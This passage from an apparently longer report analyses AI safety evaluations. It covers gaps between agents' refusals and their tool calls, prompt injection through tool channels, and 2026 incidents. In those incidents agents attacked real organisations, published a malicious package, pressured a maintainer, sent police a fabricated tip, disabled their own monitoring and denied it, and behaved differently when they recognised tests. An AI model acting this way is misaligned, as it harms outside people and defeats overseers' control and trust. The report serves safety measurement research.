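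The GAP rate depends heavily on the denominator. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, 28% of all GPT-5.2 runs were GAP cases. But of the 266 runs in which the model refused in its text, 211 (79%) contained a forbidden call. Someone who took a refusal as a sign that the run was safe would be wrong about four times out of five. A low GAP rate can be just as misleading, because a model that never refuses has no GAP cases, whatever calls it makes. With the same prompt, DeepSeek V3.2 had a GAP rate of only 1%, although half of its runs contained a forbidden call.

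Some GAP cases are less serious than the definition suggests. The tools run before the final message, so a model may have looked up a record, recognised that it was confidential and withheld it. In a real system, though, the query would still have reached the database. Every run also had tools available, so the benchmark compares a model's words with its actions only in that setting. It does not test whether the model would have refused the same request in an ordinary chat.

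The differences between models are also hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no tool calls in 74% of neutral runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools. But calling no tool is often the correct response to a forbidden request, so comparing only runs with tool calls leaves out many of Claude's successes. DeepSeek is a clearer example of avoidance. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, its rate of safe runs rose from 21% to 50%, largely because it made fewer calls of every kind.

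### Instructions that arrive through a tool

Agents also read text that nobody in the conversation wrote, such as tool descriptions and web pages, which exposes them to prompt injection. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, measured whether models follow a malicious instruction more readily from such a source than from the user. They tested ten open-weight models on 98 cases, keeping the malicious text identical and changing only where it appeared. Their Safety Asymmetry Score for a model M is

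SAS(M) = ASR_tool(M) − ASR_chat(M)

where ASR is the attack success rate, the share of scored cases in which the attack worked. A positive score means that the model is more vulnerable to instructions that arrive through tools.

This score mixes two changes, because in the tool condition the instruction comes from a different source and the model also has tools to carry it out. Syed and Yasaei therefore added a condition in which the user gives the instruction and the model has the same tools. Subtracting this condition's success rate from ASR_tool gives a second score, SAS_trust, which isolates the effect of the source. The table shows average attack success rates for five "agent-native" models, whose developers advertise training for tool use, and five general models.

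| | From the user, no tools | From the user, tools available | Through a tool | SAS | SAS_trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-native models | 24.3% | 52.5% | 40.9% | +16.5 | −11.6 |
| General models | 54.0% | 77.7% | 41.9% | −12.2 | −35.8 |

Both groups were much more likely to follow a malicious instruction from the user when they had tools. With tools available, both followed the instruction less often when it came through a tool than when the user gave it. Qwen3 Next 80B complied in 16.0% of cases without tools, 83.7% when the user gave the instruction with tools available, and 41.5% when the instruction came through a tool. The third rate is 25.5 points above the first, which gives an SAS of +25.5, and 42.2 points below the second, which gives an SAS_trust of −42.2. SAS alone would suggest that the model follows instructions from tools too readily.

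Models also followed malicious instructions more often in a tool's description than in its output. Agent-native models followed 53.3% of those in descriptions and 6.7% of those in outputs. For general models, the rates were 46.0% and 16.7%. The description and output rates come from separate groups of 50 and 24 cases, so this comparison is less controlled than the paired ones.

Part of the increase from the first column to the second may come from how the replies were scored. A language model judged the replies without tools and missed some successful attacks that a human annotator counted, which makes the models look safer in plain conversation than they were. The absolute rates also depend heavily on the test. Across the ten models, 16% to 73% of Syed and Yasaei's own attacks through tool descriptions succeeded, compared with only 1.8% to 20.8% of those in MCPTox, an existing benchmark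 with more realistic tools.

Testers also need to adapt their attacks to the mode they are testing. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper with nearly the same title as Cartagena and Teixeira's, reports that attacks on two models succeeded 24% to 60% more often when the models were calling tools. Attacks copied unchanged from conversation were less effective against the agent, but attacks tailored to its situation achieved aims that had failed against the model alone. A developer that only reruns its chat attacks on an agent could therefore underestimate the risk.

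### Attempted and completed violations

A system with safeguards has at least two failure rates: how often the model attempts a forbidden action, and how often the software fails to block it. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, studied this in a simulated bank with two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. The rules banned any single transfer above $1,000 and splitting a payment to evade that limit. The models received the same requests under three conditions: without tools, with tools and a system that recorded violations but allowed them, and with tools and a system that blocked violations.

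In conversation, a model refused a request to move $2,000 as an internal correction. When it had tools and the system allowed violations, it made two transfers of $1,000. When the system blocked violations, it tried to send the full amount at once. On requests that involved some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of cases when the system blocked them, and completed them in 41% of cases when the system allowed them.

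Counting only completed transfers would halve the failure rate, but this doesn't show that a safeguard stopped half of the attempts, because the two percentages come from different settings and the permissive one blocked nothing. Yu and her co-authors attribute the difference to execution constraints without showing which ones. The study's design also explains part of the difference between tool use and conversation, since a model without tools cannot make a forbidden transfer. The relevant measure for conversation is how often a model's advice broke the rules. Llama 3.1 never gave such advice, while Mistral 7B did so in 18% of cases in two of the categories.

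Cartagena and Teixeira's benchmark offers a cleaner comparison because it records every forbidden call before any safeguard acts. With a neutral system prompt, software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data cut the LEAK rate by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model. The software had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although a change of less than about 10 points could have gone undetected. The rate of completed violations therefore depends on both the model and its safeguards, and may be different in a deployment mode with weaker safeguards.

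### Safe agents and incapable ones

An agent can also avoid harm because it is incapable of doing the task. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 moments from real phone use when the next tap could cause harm, such as when a screen asks for payment before a download. They asked eight phone agents for their next action and sorted the answers into three classes. A safe action deals with the risk correctly, for example by asking the user before paying. An unsafe action takes the harmful step, such as confirming the payment. The remaining answers do nothing useful, such as tapping an irrelevant part of the screen. The table gives results for four of the agents on the 684 cases that a program could score.

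| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | No harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 89.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 92.1% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 65.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 90.5% |

AutoGLM 9B, a small model, did no harm in 90.5% of cases, slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it chose the safe action less than a third as often as Gemini did, and in most of the cases where it did no harm, it also did nothing useful. An update that made it better at finding the right buttons could make it more dangerous even if its judgement did not change.

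More capable agents are not necessarily more harmful. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 completed almost the same share of ordinary phone tasks, 53.0% and 52.8%, but MobileAgent took the unsafe action more than four times as often. A comparison between deployment modes needs the same three classes, because a model can appear safe with a tool simply because it cannot use it. In the joint government exercise, incompetence could instead make an agent appear unsafe, because botching a harmless task counted as a failure.

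Benchmarks of general ability can also merge harmful actions with unfinished work. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks with tools from 121 servers. Some tasks include forbidden effects, such as deleting or overwriting the wrong data. An agent fails a task if it causes a forbidden effect or never finishes. The best model solved 51.2% of the tasks in all three of its attempts, but because both kinds of failure count, the other 48.8% is not a rate of harm. Success across the models fell from 39% on tasks that needed one or two tool calls in sequence to 13% on those that needed five or more, which suggests that many failures were unfinished work.

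### Scaffolds and answer formats

In Gringras's experiment, two of the three scaffolds barely changed the pooled safety score. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 percentage points, from 75.9% to 68.6%. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part in a separate call, and combines the answers. At first sight, the drop suggests that splitting up a task makes a model less safe.

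Much of the drop probably came from missing answer options. Three of the four safety benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, and the scaffold usually sent the model parts of a question without the options. Gringras checked this by restoring the options for 200 questions on social bias and truthfulness. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for a fifth, Llama 4. The new prompt also told the model to consider the options, so that instruction may account for some of the recovery.

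Answer format had a large effect even without map-reduce. Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of answers that resisted sycophancy rose from 33.7% in multiple-choice form to 53.3% in open-ended form, and the score on the bias test rose from 94.3% to 99.2%. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the others, so these gaps include differences between graders. Replacing the language-model judge with a simple search for refusal phrases would also have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings about refusal.

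The other two scaffolds involved little use of tools. One, ReAct, lets a model alternate between reasoning and tool calls, but its only tools were a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. The model used a tool in about a quarter of the ReAct runs for which Gringras had records. The other scaffold added a second call to the model, in which it criticised its own answer.

Averaging also hid some large effects. The map-reduce scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 much more sycophantic and Llama 4 much less so. These changes largely cancelled out, so the pooled difference was only 0.4 points. Averaged over all four benchmarks, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 15.5 points and DeepSeek V3.2's by 15.1, while raising Llama 4's by 0.9.

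Gringras also estimated how reliably a single composite safety score would distinguish between models, using a coefficient that ranges from 0 (not consistently) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate, based on 60,112 scored responses out of 62,808 collected, was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The composite could therefore be anything from almost useless to very good. Because of this uncertainty, Gringras advises against using such a score by itself to decide whether to deploy a model.

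### The size of the gap

In the experiments with matched requests, models refused less often with tools than in conversation, but the size of the drop varied. Refusal fell by an average of 39 points in eight open-weight models, by 11 to 40 points in the three models of the tool-framing study, and by only about 4 points in the five proprietary models that accept images. Most of the evidence for a large drop comes from open-weight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one proprietary model named in the tool-framing study, had the smallest drop there.

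The gap is best established for harmful actions, such as fraud, forbidden transfers and access to confidential records, though it varies among these too. With a neutral prompt, the six models Cartagena and Teixeira tested avoided forbidden tool calls in an average of 56% of runs in human resources but only 20% in education. Hate speech shows little sign of a comparable gap. Gringras also found no general decline in truthfulness or resistance to bias when a scaffold left the question intact.

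No experiment has measured how much of the gap comes from the method of measurement. Gringras's study found format effects of roughly 5 to 20 points. If the two modes had different formats or graders, that alone could account for a difference of 4 points, although the experiment that found this difference varied the structure of the prompt separately. The drops of 40 points or more are at least twice as large as any of the pooled format effects, so measurement alone is unlikely to explain them. Comparisons between separate test suites, such as the two government exercises, are the least informative about the size of the gap.

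These experiments mostly vary the tools and not the supervision, so they cannot show how much it would help to have a person approve each action. But they do show that relying on a pooled rate is risky. Rodríguez and colleagues found that models failed to refuse an average of 7.8% of harmful requests in conversation and 47% when told to use tools. At those rates, a suite with 95% of its tests in conversation and 5% with tools would have a pooled failure rate of 9.8%.

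## Unsupervised operation and the gap between tests and use

Many agents now work for hours without anyone approving their actions, and in 2026 some attacked real companies and people. The best-documented cases happened during tests of hacking skill. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release safety audits gave no warning of behaviour this serious.

### What human approval changes

The better reviewers are at stopping harmful actions, the more a supervised test understates the rate of harm without supervision. Suppose a model attempts a harmful action in a share a of its runs, and the people who approve its actions stop a share c of those attempts. Harm occurs in a share a(1 − c) of supervised runs. Without reviewers, c is zero and the rate is a. A developer that finds harm in 1% of supervised runs should expect it in 2% of unsupervised runs if its reviewers stopped half of the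 attempts, and in 10% if they stopped nine in ten.

The share c is hard to estimate from ordinary use. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts, but most of these prompts presumably concern harmless actions, so the approval rate doesn't measure how often users would let harmful ones through.

Unsupervised runs also last longer. The runs in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems took between 10 and 34 hours. In a run that long, the record of the agent's work outgrows the amount of text the model can process at once, so the scaffold replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. The agent then works from the summary, including any errors in it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an attack by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a real software maintainer. The further the model got into its task,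 the more often it said, when asked, that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. A test that lasts a few minutes could miss this change.

An AI system can also do damage before anyone looks at its finished work. In one of Anthropic's cases, a malicious software package was publicly available for about an hour. In that time 15 real systems installed it, so a review of the run the next morning would have been too late to prevent the installations.

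Better models may increase the amount of unsupervised work. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released, but also that people used it more autonomously than any earlier model. A model can fail less often in each mode and still produce as many failures overall, or more, if users move their work into the riskier modes.

### Approval, monitoring and beliefs about being tested

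People may call an agent unsupervised because nobody approves its actions, because nobody monitors it, or because it does not think it is being tested. These conditions can occur separately.

Approval means a person must agree before an action takes effect. Monitoring means a person or program watches the run and can stop it or raise an alarm. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the model's actions, so there is monitoring without human approval. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar check that the company added to its own testing after the incidents of 2026. If a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

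Monitors differ in what they catch. In September 2026 Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had studied most closely. The classifiers that protect its public model Claude Fable 5 against misuse for hacking would have blocked all three, and the classifiers in auto mode would have blocked two. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the run would have missed the most serious incident, because the model had wrongly written that the environment was simulated. "No approval" therefore covers several deployment modes, and a failure rate measured with a blocking classifier does not apply to a mode without one.

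Agents can sometimes change their own monitoring. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. A developer that tests agents with monitoring on therefore cannot assume that it will stay on during use.

A model's beliefs about its situation are separate from whether anyone is watching it. A model can mistake a real system for a simulation even when unsupervised, or recognise a safety test designed to look like ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish between simulation awareness, in which a model reasons that its surroundings are artificial, and evaluation awareness, in which it reasons that someone is testing its conduct. These can bias a test in opposite directions, because a model may be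 more willing to attack a target it thinks is simulated but may behave better than usual if it suspects its conduct is being tested.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations in six of these runs.

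All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look for the data.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised in every run that the system was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 published the malicious package. It noted early in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets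 and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realised the company was real.

Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how far a model acts as its developers intend). It withdrew this judgement in September, after its researchers reran parts of the transcripts with different evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

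By then Anthropic had also found a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed these, finding the four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

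In all four cases, a single agent ran without human approval, with an open connection that nobody knew about and without the safeguards against hacking that protect released models. The runs were part of Anthropic's regular pre-release evaluations of how well a model can hack. The company's separate safety tests had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution, but it has since added one.

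Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. This is a reasonable argument against using the incidents to predict what customers will see. However, Anthropic warns that building evaluations that represent how a model behaves in deployment is an open research problem, so its assurance about ordinary use remains partly untested.

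### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation of seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. Across ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

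In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI had no one approving the agent's actions, so only the maintainer's refusal stopped the attack. AISI found no real-world harm, but noted that in several cases people's vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. It had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran, so general security monitoring detected the unsanctioned actions, three days after the first one. These configurations of the models are not on sale, so figures released with the commercial products would not have covered them. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

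The test design contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task seem impossible to solve within the permitted scope. But agents also acted this way in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not seemed clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

Pooling the 122 runs across models hid most of the problem with Mythos 5. Ten runs included unsanctioned actions, a pooled rate of 8.2%. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the other one in 35 runs, or 3%, and the remaining five models had none in 44 combined runs.

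With only 43 runs, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 is about 11% to 35%. Even this is probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

### OpenAI's cases and Anthropic's October disclosures

The Hugging Face incident also happened in a cybersecurity evaluation. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that OpenAI had intentionally disabled the safety classifiers that normally restrict hacking, and that it later deactivated an internal research prototype. A figure published at the release of a public model, tested with its classifiers on, would not have covered this setup. For example, OpenAI's 3.4% rate of misaligned outcomes in simulated office work was measured on a different model with different tasks and permissions.

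Fortune (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. Nineteen cases would be alarming in a thousand runs but much less so in a hundred million. A developer may also publish more cases because it searched more thoroughly, so one that reports none is not necessarily safer.

Such behaviour also occurs outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups further cases into four categories: Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and worked around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the earlier incidents and judges their real-world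 impact to be minimal.

In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model invented a witness account and sent it to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions." The police system marked the tip as spam. Two months passed before anyone detected and reported the false tip, a delay the police called unacceptable. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such actions.

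The task was ordinary web browsing, with no instruction to attack anything, so the October disclosures weaken the argument that unsanctioned actions occur only in hacking exercises, although these cases were milder. The browsing was unsupervised and took place on live websites, where submitting a form has consequences that it would not have on a simulated page. A score from a chat test or from browsing simulated pages would therefore not measure how often a model contacts real institutions with false information.

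### How the denominator changes the rate

Anthropic and UK AISI both published how many runs or transcripts they searched, so readers can calculate rates. The table counts Anthropic runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, and AISI runs in which a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

| Cases searched | Total | With an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
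| Anthropic, evaluation runs that could have reached the internet | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, all transcripts in the wider search | About 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| UK AISI, all seven models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |
| UK AISI, Mythos 5 only | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| UK AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| UK AISI, the other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Anthropic's two rates differ by a factor of almost 3,000, although they cover nearly the same incidents. The wider search includes training environments, evaluations unrelated to hacking, and logs of subagents (agents that carry out part of another agent's task). Most of these transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack a real company, so dividing by all of them is an extreme case of the dilution described earlier.

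Even 141,006 is probably too large a denominator for judging how a model behaves when it meets a real system during a difficult exercise. To study that situation directly, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

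Anthropic designed the exercise to reproduce conditions that had already led to an attack, so the 80% figure is not a failure rate for ordinary use either. Estimating the risk in use also requires knowing how often unsupervised agents meet such conditions. As a hypothetical example, if agents met them in one run in 10,000 and attacked in 80% of those runs, there would be eight attacks per 100,000 runs. The rate might be far lower at a company that runs agents on tightly specified tasks and higher at one that regularly gives them impossible tasks.

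The searches may also have missed some failures. Anthropic's first search missed a set of relevant transcripts, and the affected organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Counts of incidents found this way are therefore minimum figures.

### The Auto Mode case

Prompt injection attacks on Claude Code had very different success rates in two tests of what appears to be the same deployment mode. In the test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack on Claude Code in auto mode succeeded across 72 scenarios run ten times each. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then reported that roughly 60 to 80% of attempts succeeded in a small sample.

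Both results can be correct, because they come from different attacks. The commissioned test averaged over a fixed set of scenarios, and zero successes in 720 attempts can show at most that attacks like those rarely work. Rehberger's result applies to the attack he tried, and does not show that 60 to 80% of all attacks would succeed or how often people attempt them.

Rehberger's percentage is imprecise because the sample is small, but that cannot explain the difference. For example, if seven of ten attempts had succeeded (an invented count in that range), the 95% confidence interval would be about 40% to 89%. Even the lower end would be far above the result of the commissioned test.

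An average over scenarios can also hide an attack that works well. Suppose Trajectory Labs had added a 73rd scenario in which 70% of attempts succeeded, while the other 72 stayed at zero. The average would have risen to just under 1%. An attacker who knows about the successful method has no reason to use the others, so the relevant rate for that attacker is 70%. To measure accidental failures, a developer can try to match the mix of scenarios in its tests to the mix in actual use, but deliberate attackers choose their own mix and may change it after the results appear.

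This limits what a commissioned test can show, even when an outside firm runs it competently. The 0.00% result was useful for comparing products, since the same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review. It was much weaker evidence that nobody could break into auto mode.

### Models that recognise a test

Developers usually assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in the same situation in real use. If the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, this assumption fails even when the tools, permissions and safeguards are identical. Situations the model recognises as tests and those it does not then form two strata.

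Let s be the share of tests that a model recognises, p_T its failure rate in those tests, and p_N its failure rate in the rest. The measured failure rate is

r = s·p_T + (1 − s)·p_N

In real use, where there is usually no test to recognise, the relevant rate is closer to p_N. The limit derived earlier for a single mode applies here too:

p_N ≤ r/(1 − s)

If a model recognises 90% of tests and the measured failure rate is 1%, it could fail up to 10% of the time when it does not recognise a test. If it recognises 99%, it could fail every time it does not recognise one. If it recognises every test, the developer has no measurements of how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and more tests of the same kind will not provide any.

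Järviniemi and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises based on the July incident. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the scope of its task. The table also gives the share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, and the main reason it gave for not going through with an attack.

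| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
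| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical barriers |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 had much lower attack rates, but they also suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

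The two models scored zero for different reasons. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed attacks but never delivered one, mainly because it ran into practical obstacles or expected to. A more capable version might overcome those obstacles. Opus 5.5 never developed and tested an attack, and usually reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. This is more reassuring, though the model may have behaved this way because it was being tested.

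The 32% for GPT-6 Astra may instead be too high. The model correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might attack less often if it believed the targets were real. The attacks still went beyond its instructions, and an agent that mistakes real systems for simulated ones would act on the same reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models claim to be in a simulation even in deployment, and recommend treating harmful actions in tests as important evidence even when the model states that nothing is real.

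Measuring s is also difficult. A model's written reasoning does not include every consideration, and asking the model directly may suggest the answer. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when the researchers later asked about the purpose of the exercise, 45% of its answers identified it as at least partly such a test. Neither figure is necessarily the share of runs in which recognition affected the model's behaviour.

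Comparing recognised with unrecognised tests is inconclusive, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Crude simulations, for example, are presumably easier to recognise, but they may also offer easier or less tempting opportunities to do harm. A better experiment keeps the situation the same and changes what the model is told about it. Järviniemi and colleagues did this by adding evidence to the compaction summary from the July run that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. All tool calls in these experiments went to a simulator without internet access.

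After an average of about four edits, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it kept attacking in every observed sample, even with 16 edits. When explicitly told not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The mistaken belief that they were in a simulation therefore cannot fully explain the attacks. As in the tool-use experiments, the models' answers did not match their actions, so asking a model about its intentions is a poor substitute for observing a run.

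The two organisations' simulations also gave very different rates for the same models. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully about 30% of the time in Anthropic's exercise, but tried to deliver malicious code in 1% or less of AISI's runs. The exercises and the definitions of harm differed, so the results don't contradict each other. In Anthropic's exercise, the models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, so the company is cautious about applying the 30% to the real world. Estimating a failure rate for real unsupervised work still requires deciding which simulation resembles it more closely.

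### Teams of agents

A developer may also test one agent while its customers run several together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) examines why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of this difference in safety came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others might act. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems.

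More discussion between agents, whether in a group chat or through criticism of one another's work, did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead did help, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. Two teams with the same model, tools and permissions can therefore fail at different rates because they divide responsibility differently, so testing a team with a safety lead provides little evidence about how a team without one will perform.

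Anthropic's four incidents each involved agents working alone, so serious failures do not require teamwork. Separate runs can still become connected without anyone planning a team. In AISI's test, agents reused what earlier agents had left online. An evaluation that resets its simulated environment after every run would not detect such connections, but agents that share a code repository or the public internet can affect one another for as long as their messages and accounts remain there.

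## Simpson's paradox in comparisons between models

Pooling can hide a dangerous mode within one system, and it can also rank two systems in the wrong order. In Simpson's paradox, the model that does better in every mode does worse overall. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat tests | 90 of 9,000 failed (1%) | 40 of 5,000 failed (0.8%) |
| Agent tests | 100 of 1,000 failed (10%) | 400 of 5,000 failed (8%) |
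| All tests | 190 of 10,000 failed (1.9%) | 440 of 10,000 failed (4.4%) |

Model B fails a fifth less often than model A in both modes, so anyone giving both models the same mix of work could expect a fifth fewer failures from B. But B's pooled failure rate is more than twice A's, because half of B's tests were in the riskier mode, compared with a tenth of A's. A buyer who looked only at the pooled rates would choose the worse model, and B's developer would look careless because it tested agents more thoroughly.

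A significance test would not reveal the mistake. The pooled gap of 2.5 percentage points is about ten times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it. Within the modes, the gap in chat could easily be due to chance, and the gap for agents is borderline. The wrong ranking would therefore seem better supported than the right one.

### What a reversal requires

Two models' pooled rates can differ because the models fail at different rates within the modes, or because their test mixes differ. If pₖ and wₖ are A's failure rates and test shares, and qₖ and vₖ are B's, then

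r_A − r_B = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ) + Σ (wₖ − vₖ)qₖ

In the example, the differences within modes raise A's rate by 0.38 points relative to B's. The difference in test mix lowers it by 2.88 points, which leaves A 2.5 points below B.

If the test mixes are identical, wₖ equals vₖ and the second sum is zero, which leaves only a weighted average of the differences within the modes. If B has the lower failure rate in every mode, its pooled failure rate must also be lower, so a reversal is impossible. A developer could still run 10,000 tests on one model and 1,000 on the other, as long as each mode makes up the same share of both sets.

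With two modes, the ranking can reverse only if the model with the lower separate rates has a larger share of its tests in the riskier mode. The models' ranges of failure rates must also overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that a pooled rate always lies between the lowest and highest separate rates. No choice of test mixes could therefore reverse the ranking if B's rate in its worst mode were below A's rate in its best. Some choice will reverse it if the ranges overlap. In the example, they run from 1% to 10% for A and from 0.8% to 8% for B. With A's mix unchanged, B's pooled rate would exceed A's once agent tests made up more than about 15% of B's total.

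### Kidney stone treatments

A classic medical example is a comparison of kidney stone treatments in London hospitals. *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (1986), by Charig and colleagues, counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. By this measure, open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and a keyhole operation in 83%. The online article *Confounding* gives the results by stone size.

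| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Keyhole operation | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery had a higher success rate than the keyhole operation for both small and large stones, but a lower rate overall. This was because doctors tried to avoid such a major operation unless the stones were very large, and large stones are harder to treat. Three quarters of the patients who had open surgery had large stones, compared with less than a quarter of those who had the keyhole operation.

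*Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* applies a condition named after the statistician Jerome Cornfield to these figures. A third factor can reverse a comparison only if it makes more difference to the outcome than the treatments appear to make. Success rates differed by 16 percentage points between small and large stones but by only 5 between the two operations, so a reversal was possible. The condition is not sufficient, because the ranking could not have reversed if both operations had been used on the same mix of stones.

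The figures are stronger evidence of what pooling can do than of which operation is better. The 95% confidence intervals for the difference between the operations include zero for small stones, for large stones and for all patients together. *Confounding* points out that another factor, such as whether an experienced surgeon was available, could also have influenced both the choice of operation and its result.

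### Antibiotics in eight Dutch hospitals

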